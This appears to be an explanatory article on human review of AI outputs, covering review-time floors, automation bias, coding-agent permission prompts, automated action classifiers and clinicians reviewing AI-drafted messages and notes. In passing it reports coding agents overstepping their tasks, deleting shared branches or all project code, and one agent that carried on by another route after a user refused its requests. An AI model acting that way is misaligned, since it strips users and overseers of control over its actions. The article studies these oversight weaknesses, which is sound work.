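# Required item-by-item decisions and minimum review times for AI outputs

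## What the controls are and why approvals become automatic

Human review of AI output requires a person to approve what an AI system produces before it takes effect, for example before a payment goes out, a letter reaches a customer or code runs. Organisations rely on it because AI systems make mistakes that other software cannot dependably detect, and because someone has to answer for the result. In some settings the law also requires the review to be meaningful. However, people who approve long runs of mostly correct items tend to stop examining them, and an approval given without examination can look the same in the records as a real one.

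At an example company, an AI system reads supplier invoices and fills in the payee, bank account, amount and tax code for each payment. A clerk sees each proposed payment on a screen, with a link to the scanned invoice and an "approve" button. The number of payments that reach her in a day is the *production volume*. She can accept, edit, reject or escalate each payment, and the decision she records is her *disposition*. The *override rate* is the share of payments that she rejects or changes in substance, such as by correcting an account number. Reformatting a date does not count.

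Suppose one payment carries the account number of a different supplier. The clerk will find out only if she opens the scan and compares the digits. *Review depth* is how much of an item and its evidence she actually checks. A *click-through approval* is one she gives without checking enough to notice an error, whether or not the payment contains one. If she accepts a wrong payment, that is *over-reliance*. Her *catch rate* is the share of wrong items that she stops or corrects. The company seldom knows this rate for real work because nobody has a list of the errors she missed, but it can estimate the rate by placing known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among the real payments. The software can easily log *dwell time*, which is how long a payment is open in front of her, including any time she spends on the phone.

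### What each control can force

A *forced-disposition point* is a step that no item can pass until a person has recorded a decision on it. A payment therefore cannot be approved just because a timer ran out, and an auditor can later find out who approved it. But the clerk can meet the requirement by pressing "accept" four hundred times in a row without reviewing anything.

A *review-time floor* is a minimum time per item. The system either blocks approval until that time has passed or flags or voids approvals made sooner. The clerk can meet the minimum without spending that time reviewing the payment, for example by looking out of the window or by opening ten payments in separate browser tabs so that their timers run at once.

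Monitoring of review depth shows patterns after approvals are made, but it doesn't force a reviewer to do anything at the time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, lists what to track: the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, dwell time, escalation rate, override rate and the detection rate for seeded errors. Most of these are indirect measures. For example, a falling dwell time may mean that the clerk has stopped reading or that she has become good at the job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models write and test, draws a firmer conclusion that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This holds only over enough items. If 1% of payments contain errors, a careful clerk has about a four in five chance of finding nothing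 to override in a batch of twenty, but less than a one in a hundred chance in a batch of five hundred.

None of the controls forces attention. They can close off some ways of avoiding it, or make the avoidance visible later.

### Variants that get confused

Discussions of these controls often confuse batch sign-off with item-level sign-off. Batch sign-off lets a clerk select a page of fifty payments and approve them all at once. The log may then show fifty approvals under her name, with only the identical timestamps revealing that she approved them together. Item-level sign-off requires a separate decision for each payment. A forced-disposition point is item-level by definition, so adding a "select all" box removes it.

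Typing a required reason takes more effort than repeating a required click, which takes almost none. A good reason, such as "account matches page 2 of scan", also gives a second person something to check. But a reviewer can still meet the requirement with a bad reason, such as a single full stop or the first option in the menu.

Delays cause the most confusion because the word covers two designs with different purposes. In the first, the software shows the clerk the scanned invoice but holds back the AI's proposed account number until she has had time to read it, or until she has typed in the number she sees. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people think before they accept advice, and it keeps her from relying on the proposal while she reads. In the second, the proposal is on the screen from the start and only the approve button is delayed. Evidence that the first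 design improves decisions does not carry over to the second.

A minimum review time can be hard or soft. A hard minimum disables the approve button for, say, thirty seconds. A soft minimum allows a four-second approval but flags it for later review. A hard minimum makes automatic approvals harder to detect, because people who would have clicked after four seconds now click just after thirty, and the log no longer shows which approvals were rushed. A soft minimum keeps that evidence, but if the approval was for a payment, the money may have left the account before anyone checks the flag.

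### Why people stop checking

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, where the clerk pays the wrong account because the system proposed it, and errors of omission, where she lets a duplicate invoice through because no warning appeared. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies with 19,774 participants in all. Their account, which builds on earlier reviews, emphasises that people are more likely to trust automation too much when its output is hard to verify. Time pressure and workload also increase the bias, as does accuracy, because users of a system that is nearly always right come to see checking as wasted effort. Romeo and Conti also found that explanations of the AI's reasoning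 are often not enough to reduce the bias, and can deepen misplaced trust among less experienced staff, whereas more effort spent on verification did reduce complacency. The finding on verification effort is the best argument in their review for controls that act on the reviewer's behaviour.

The bias can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from an actual AI, and a deployed product would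 not build trust with a run of correct answers and then err in 30% of cases. The figures therefore measure how people respond to supposed machine advice, not hospital error rates.

Other evidence points to weaker automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found participants from the United States Military Academy less prone to it than the general public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. An accounts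 clerk checking invoices is closer to the experts than to the online workers, so the worst laboratory results probably overstate her bias.

Her private doubts may not help much, though. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study, the participants were mostly nurses. They reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

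People also miss things because they are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had observers look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, and they were also much quicker to declare empty displays empty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same effect in a hospital screening service. They added 50 positive and 50 negative mammograms to the service's normal work over nine months, then had six radiologists read the same hundred in a single session. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice than in the session, where half the cases were cancers.

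*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separates sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from a non-target, from criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they say "target". Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it raised the criterion substantially, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Signs of publication bias suggest that the true shift is smaller. Professional expertise made no reliable difference. In the clerk's case, she can still recognise a wrong account number as well as ever, but after three hundred good payments she wants more proof before she will call one bad.

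It is uncertain how far this transfers from pictures to documents. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift is larger when people learn after every trial whether they were right, and reviewers of AI output seldom get such feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people did the opposite and counted more things as targets when targets became rare. The hospital result is the main reason to expect the effect in ordinary working conditions.

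Findings conflict on whether slowing people down cures the low-prevalence effect, which matters a good deal for minimum review times. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many misses are hasty keypresses. Observers knew the target was there but had already pressed the wrong key, and they fixed the mistake when the experiment let them correct their last response. Caruso and colleagues also cite work in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried by Wolfe and colleagues, and the one that forced slower responses did not raise detection. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which tests a remedy close to seeded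 errors, calls the effect stubborn.

An experiment on mind wandering may explain why a minimum review time does so little on its own. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them after about every fourth trial whether they had been thinking about the task. When their minds had wandered, they were less accurate, and their correct "no target" answers took slightly longer. So a long review can be a sign of inattention, and a thirty-second minimum per payment doesn't ensure that the clerk is thinking about the payment.

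Throughput targets can also make approvals automatic. A manager who asks for sixty approvals an hour allows an average of one minute for each, whatever the written procedure requires, and a clerk who opens every scan will look slow beside a colleague who opens none. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites some evidence from patent offices that this time pressure matters. When promotions reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

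### The capacity condition

Naito turns the point about time into an inequality. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one item takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available at that depth. Substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

Coverage is the ratio C/(V × L). When it drops below one, either some items get no review or each gets less than it needs. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. It is difficult to use because a company has to measure L for its own work.

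Say the clerk has six hours a day for reviewing, and a proper check of one payment takes three minutes. At 100 payments a day she needs 300 of her 360 minutes. Then the company extends the AI system to all its branches, and volume goes up fourfold:

400 payments × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes needed, 360 available, coverage 0.30.

If 2% of payments are wrong and a proper check catches nine errors in ten, she used to let through one wrong payment every five days. Now she can properly check only 120 payments a day and must click through the other 280, so she misses nearly six wrong payments every day. Volume has quadrupled, but undetected errors have increased about 29-fold. The problem doesn't show in the records, because she catches slightly more errors per day than before (2.2 against 1.8). Her override rate has fallen from 1.8% to 0.5%, which a manager could easily read as a sign that the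 AI has improved. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect and get no feedback from the ones they miss.

When an AI system improves, fewer errors per item get past reviewers, even though people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, reviewers would miss 35 targets in 1,000 items containing 500, and 3 in 1,000 items containing 10. But the total number of missed errors still rises if the volume of items grows faster than the error rate falls.

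Naito calculates that if the load V × L grows by 30% a year, doubling the review staff postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. His argument that overload is bound to persist applies to places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit as much as they like, but a company that runs its own AI agents can reduce their output. When load exceeds the reviewers' budget, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers, and letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions so that they never reach the queue.

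A minimum review time doesn't increase reviewers' capacity, but it can make a shortage visible. If the clerk must spend three minutes on each payment and can't run several timers at once in separate tabs, she can approve at most 120 payments in her six hours. That leaves 280 waiting each day, so by the end of the week someone has to explain a backlog of 1,400 supplier invoices.

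## Permission prompts in a coding agent

A coding agent is a program in which a language model carries out programming tasks largely by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands on the user's computer, looks at the results and decides what to do next. A command can delete a folder or publish confidential code, so most coding agents ask the user before taking such actions. The user sees the proposed command and can allow it once, allow it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse it.

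Each permission prompt requires a decision, because the agent cannot run the command until the user answers. There is no minimum review time, so an approval after half a second counts as much as one after a minute, and the user doesn't have to give a reason.

Products differ in what triggers a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it changes a file in the user's project, whereas OpenAI's Codex does not. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. They report that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

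After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Many also turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules are very broad. 5% of users allow any command, and another 43% let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. In a small survey in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents said they chose "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

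### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Rates this high suggest that users approve prompts without reading them, but don't prove it, since most commands are probably harmless. Measuring how often users catch deliberately planted errors would be a better test.

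Anthropic used permission prompts in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

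Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also tested an automated classifier, a separate AI check that decides whether to allow an action, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well at any point in a session.

The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

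Anthropic sells the product and published these results in the announcement that made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The set-up is a bigger concern than sampling error, which is only about two percentage points either way with this many testers. It is hard to say whether 13.6% is too low or too high for ordinary work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can be harder to see. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server.

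Part of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect which testers had already seen 50 prompts, since people who click quickly may get through more of them. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had seen that many, or whether the planted command appeared at a random point. Still, the fall fits the low-prevalence effect.

The experiment did not test any of the remedies. Every tester got the ordinary prompt, without having to wait, type a reason or read a fuller description. The result shows how badly a prompt can perform when it only requires a decision, but not how much stricter requirements would help.

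Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded them and found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because both figures are shares of flagged sessions only.

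### Plans and commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

One reading is that the user should make the decision when the agent presents its plan. The plan is in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what they wanted before the agent has done any work. Commands come up mid-task, in code, and often just carry out something the user has already agreed to.

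But plans may simply be wrong more often than commands. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands fell short of what users wanted, users who read both with perfect care would reject them at exactly these rates. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to get a better one, so many of the rejections may be requests for edits. And a user who asks to see a plan has already decided to look at it. Rejection rates measure how often users override the agent, not how often they catch dangerous steps, and nobody has planted such a step in a plan to measure the catch rate.

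Approving a plan also doesn't settle how the agent will carry it out. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 50 of them the model went beyond its task. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Moving more of the user's attention to the plan is probably reasonable, but something still has to check the dangerous commands.

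### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described generating code under a three-hour deadline without reading any of it, then testing it and shipping it if it worked.

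The volunteers were describing their own behaviour and may have described it too favourably. Their claims are hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate, although the two studies involved different people and tasks. The study is more useful for showing what makes people look harder. About three quarters (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This helps only when a dangerous request stands out, because people will probably treat one that looks like the previous forty the same way.

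Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry. Refusals can be unclear too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit he had tried to set. A short written reason would help by showing whether the user objects to the specific command or to the action altogether.

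### Prompts that show the consequences

Even an attentive user may not learn enough from the prompt. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script may give only the script's name. A minimum review time wouldn't help in that case, because looking at the name for longer wouldn't tell the user what the script does.

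In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested permission prompts that show more information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file built from the raw invoice rows. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

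Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media took part, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each participant decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
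| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the version that stated the effect had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Reviewers also refused more legitimate requests as the prompts became fuller, with 17 of 120 refused when the effect was stated, compared with 10 for the short description.

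The study gives no reason to think that a minimum review time of 33 seconds would have helped people who saw the short description. In the table, people who took longer than 16 seconds made fewer mistakes, but they took longer because they had more to read. Those who saw the stated effect made no more unsafe approvals than those who saw the log, and they decided faster.

The groups were small and the analysis was not preregistered. The larger problem for applying the results is that half of the requests were bad. Reviewers with the shortest prompt caught 45% of them, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, where each tester saw only one bad command per session. The tasks and the people also differed, so the rarity of bad commands can't explain the whole difference, but Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk in daily use. The statements of effect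 were always correct, so nobody knows whether reviewers would notice a wrong one.

Fuller prompts also take time that users may not have. Anthropic says developers make dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take almost two hours.

### Fewer prompts and automated screening

Anthropic's response has been to stop asking users to approve most actions. On August 14, 2026 it began making *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. As Anthropic first described the design, actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without screening. A classifier checks the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast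 filter that errs towards blocking screens each action first, and a slower check re-examines whatever the filter flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch such actions in their own work. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

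In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The classifier has to infer what the user agreed to, while the user already knows. Wang and colleagues argue on similar grounds that people can't be removed from these decisions, because instructions are imprecise and no model can supply context that the user never gave. They also point out that, as of April 2026, none of the products they studied relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Auto mode has weakened that point, but Anthropic's account of the misses supports the argument about consent.

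Automated screening can also take control away from users without their knowledge. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. They found that the commercial products often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could barely see or control. With its setting on "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

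*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some discouraging evidence on whether people review permission prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on all 18 actions, while another decided on only ten that a model had picked out, including all seven that went too far. The group with fewer prompts blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% for the group with more.

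These are raw figures, and the gap between them may be chance. Making eighteen decisions in under two and a half minutes also doesn't tire people the way a working day does. Not every approval was a mistake, since 30 of the 34 people in the larger-prompt group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. But the result doesn't support the hope that people read more carefully once software has removed the harmless requests.

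A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions through prompts, and they approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action.

In Yan's experiment, the model only passed suspicious actions to a person, whereas auto mode normally blocks them itself. The 89% in Anthropic's study is therefore the software's own catch rate and doesn't measure how well people would judge the cases a classifier referred to them.

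Zhong and colleagues propose another way to cut prompts. Their system, YoloFS, holds all of an agent's file changes in a staging area, where the agent can inspect and undo its own mistakes, and the user accepts or discards what remains at the end. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents corrected the damage themselves in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed staged for the user to decide on. The system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. But the user decides on the remaining changes as a batch and can accept them all unread, as with any review of finished code.

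Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on, which is sensible given the classifier's misses. But in Anthropic's experiment, people who had already answered fifty ordinary prompts caught about one in twenty dangerous commands, so users who review changes themselves will need better prompts, and fewer than fifty of them.

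## AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors who answer patients' messages also work through a queue of AI drafts, but they can rewrite a draft as well as accept or reject it, and the reply goes out under their name. Epic, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, offers a feature that uses a language model to draft replies from the patient's message and parts of the chart. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) examines an early version, used at UC San Diego Health for messages about refills, test results, paperwork and general questions. The draft usually appeared within a minute. The doctor clicked either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply", edited or wrote the text, and sent it.

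Each reply requires a decision from a doctor, who must choose how to start it and press "send" before it goes out. The university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, uses the same software. Clinicians there cannot send a draft directly and must review it first, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025). WashU IT (2026) says of the feature at Washington University and the BJC health system, "Nothing goes out without review."

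The software lets a doctor click "Start with Draft" and then "send" without reading the message. In San Diego, it also added a default line telling the patient that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the message. Because the software adds this line by default, the line isn't evidence that the doctor did either.

### What the time logs show

Tai-Seale and colleagues compared 52 doctors who volunteered to try AI drafts with 70 doctors who did not get them. Half of the volunteers started three weeks before the others. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time (95% interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and with replies that were 17.9% longer. Writing time didn't change reliably.

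The log measures reading time from the doctor's last selection of the message to the click that starts a reply. If she opens the message, looks something up and then selects the message again, the first look doesn't count. Like any dwell time, the interval also includes interruptions. The longer reading time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that doctors were checking the drafts.

The increase was also small in absolute terms. Median reading time in the group that started first rose from 26 to 31 seconds. Five seconds is enough to read 20 words at about 240 words a minute, the speed used for the estimates in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. One of the drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues print has 103 words. Doctors may have skipped many drafts and read others in full, or they may have read them while editing.

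The Groningen figures are more detailed. They cover 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds before starting their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started blank. The extra 19 seconds would be enough to read a typical draft of 53 words once. However, the time before starting didn't depend on the length of the draft:

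| Length group | Median words in draft | Time before starting reply | Time from start to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 34 | 56 s | 43 s |
| Middle | 53 | 53 s | 74 s |
| Long | 100 | 55 s | 145 s |

A 100-word draft takes about 16 seconds longer to read than a 34-word one, yet clinicians were just as quick to start from it. They may have judged drafts by the first few lines and read the rest after clicking, which would fit the steep rise in the last column, or they may have spent that time typing. The log doesn't distinguish reading from typing, and neither column shows whether anyone opened the chart to check a fact.

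Logs are better at showing whether drafts save time, and the savings so far are small or absent. In Groningen, the median total time was 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that a New York University study found a saving of about 20 seconds per response. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes the savings as inconsistent.

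### Why the edit rate is a poor measure of review

Counting edits seems more direct, since a doctor who changes a draft must have looked at some of it, but the count depends heavily on the method. Clinicians in Groningen clicked to start from the draft in 529 of the 919 replies (58%). In 302 of these, the sent message matched less than 10% of the draft on one standard measure of word overlap, which suggests they threw most of it away. But on another standard measure, the same 302 replies had a median overlap of 58%.

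The study also reports the percentage of "words adjusted", which it calculates only from the difference in length between draft and reply. A doctor who changed "one week" to "two weeks", or who replaced the whole draft with a different message of the same length, would score zero.

A better count of edits still wouldn't show why a doctor left a draft alone. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) had nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question went to three surgeons. One wrote from scratch, one could edit an AI draft directly, and one told the AI what to change. The surgeons who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. The reported averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left alone, which is enough time to read the question and a draft of about 60 words once.

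Other surgeons then rated the answers without knowing how each had been produced. They judged the edited and unedited drafts together to be more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. Seven of the draft-based answers received harmful ratings, compared with 14 of those written from scratch. Many of the 110 unedited drafts were therefore probably fine, and a rule requiring changes to every draft would mostly have made the surgeons edit text that was already good.

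But an unedited draft didn't always mean the surgeon agreed with it. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. The surgeon says two weeks, but he left the advice in because it was "not completely wrong". He had read the draft and noticed the difference, so a minimum review time wouldn't have changed the reply. A log would record an unedited draft whether he agreed, disagreed mildly or hadn't read it. Sharma and colleagues treat such cases as automation bias.

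Edits are also ambiguous evidence of review, because a doctor can shorten a reply without correcting a wrong fact in it. In the two conditions that used drafts, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of unnecessary detail but only 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) distinguishes two ways drafts can fail. They may need so much editing that they add to the clinician's work, or poor text may reach the patient unedited. The second failure is more dangerous but lowers the edit rate, so a hospital that aims for fewer edits could be encouraging it. Fewer edits can also mean that the drafts are better. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting drafts to how individual doctors communicate improved accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%.

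The share of drafts that staff use is hard to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, so staff had more text to look at even when they had nothing to send.

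### Notes of visits

An *AI scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's medical record. The clinician edits and signs the draft, and the signature serves as the recorded decision. These notes are usually longer than replies to patients, and other clinicians may later rely on them.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

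The physicians also assessed 356 drafts for errors. They found nothing wrong with 68%, but 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

Physicians edited 85% of notes but found errors in only 32%. The two figures come from different samples, but much of the editing must have had purposes other than correcting errors. In interviews reported in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians also gave billing, legal risk and the conventions of their specialty as reasons for editing.

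The 143 untouched notes could all have been correct, since far more than 15% of drafts were correct. But if they contained serious errors at the same rate as the assessed drafts, about eight notes with a serious error went into patients' records. The editing data are consistent with both.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. In one example from *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the draft has a patient taking "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra, and the clinician changes these two words to 500 mg. Another edit adds a whole sentence, but only to say that it was a pleasure to see the patient. In the paper's sample of 200 notes from UC Irvine, 40% of the edited passages involved tests, procedures or orders and 27% involved medication, so clinicians do change many clinical facts. But the sample contains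 only notes that clinicians edited, and it cannot show what they missed.

Hospitals also differ in how clinicians edit the drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mostly deleted and reorganised text. In the emergency department study mentioned above, they mostly added it, and the median note gained 50 words and lost none. An invented finding has to be deleted or replaced, so a hospital where doctors mostly add text might want to know whether its drafts contained no invented findings or whether its doctors left them in.

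Time to signature has the same weakness as reading time, because a manager could mistake an early signature for a hasty one. In a network of emergency departments, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that clinicians finished AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients who stayed in hospital and 6.0 hours earlier for those who went home. Among clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI, active editing time was about the same, and they finished the AI-assisted notes earlier because they started them earlier.

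A small orthopaedic study, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, found that editing an AI note took an average of 66 seconds in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. The time to write a note by hand fell much less, from 85 to 78 seconds. The faster afternoon editing could mean less careful checking or simpler visits.

### Errors left after review

To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to check the text itself for errors, and the result depends on what that person counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from recorded and scripted consultations. No clinician had edited the notes. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and a third decided when they disagreed. After this process, 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed error. Some notes of telephone consultations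 described a physical examination. Two clinicians checked samples of the confirmed errors and upheld 32 of 33.

Fox and colleagues then re-ran part of the audit with different standards. When they changed only the AI reviewer's instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital that applies one standard to drafts and another to signed notes could therefore make its doctors' review look very effective or useless.

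These are errors in drafts, and the audit doesn't show how many a signing clinician would catch. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is encouraging, but speech recognition only transcribes what the doctor dictates, whereas a scribe selects what to include. The paper warns that omissions are especially hard to find because the clinician has to notice that something is missing. Omissions were the most common error in the UC Davis assessments, affecting 18% of drafts.

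### Safeguards and how to test them

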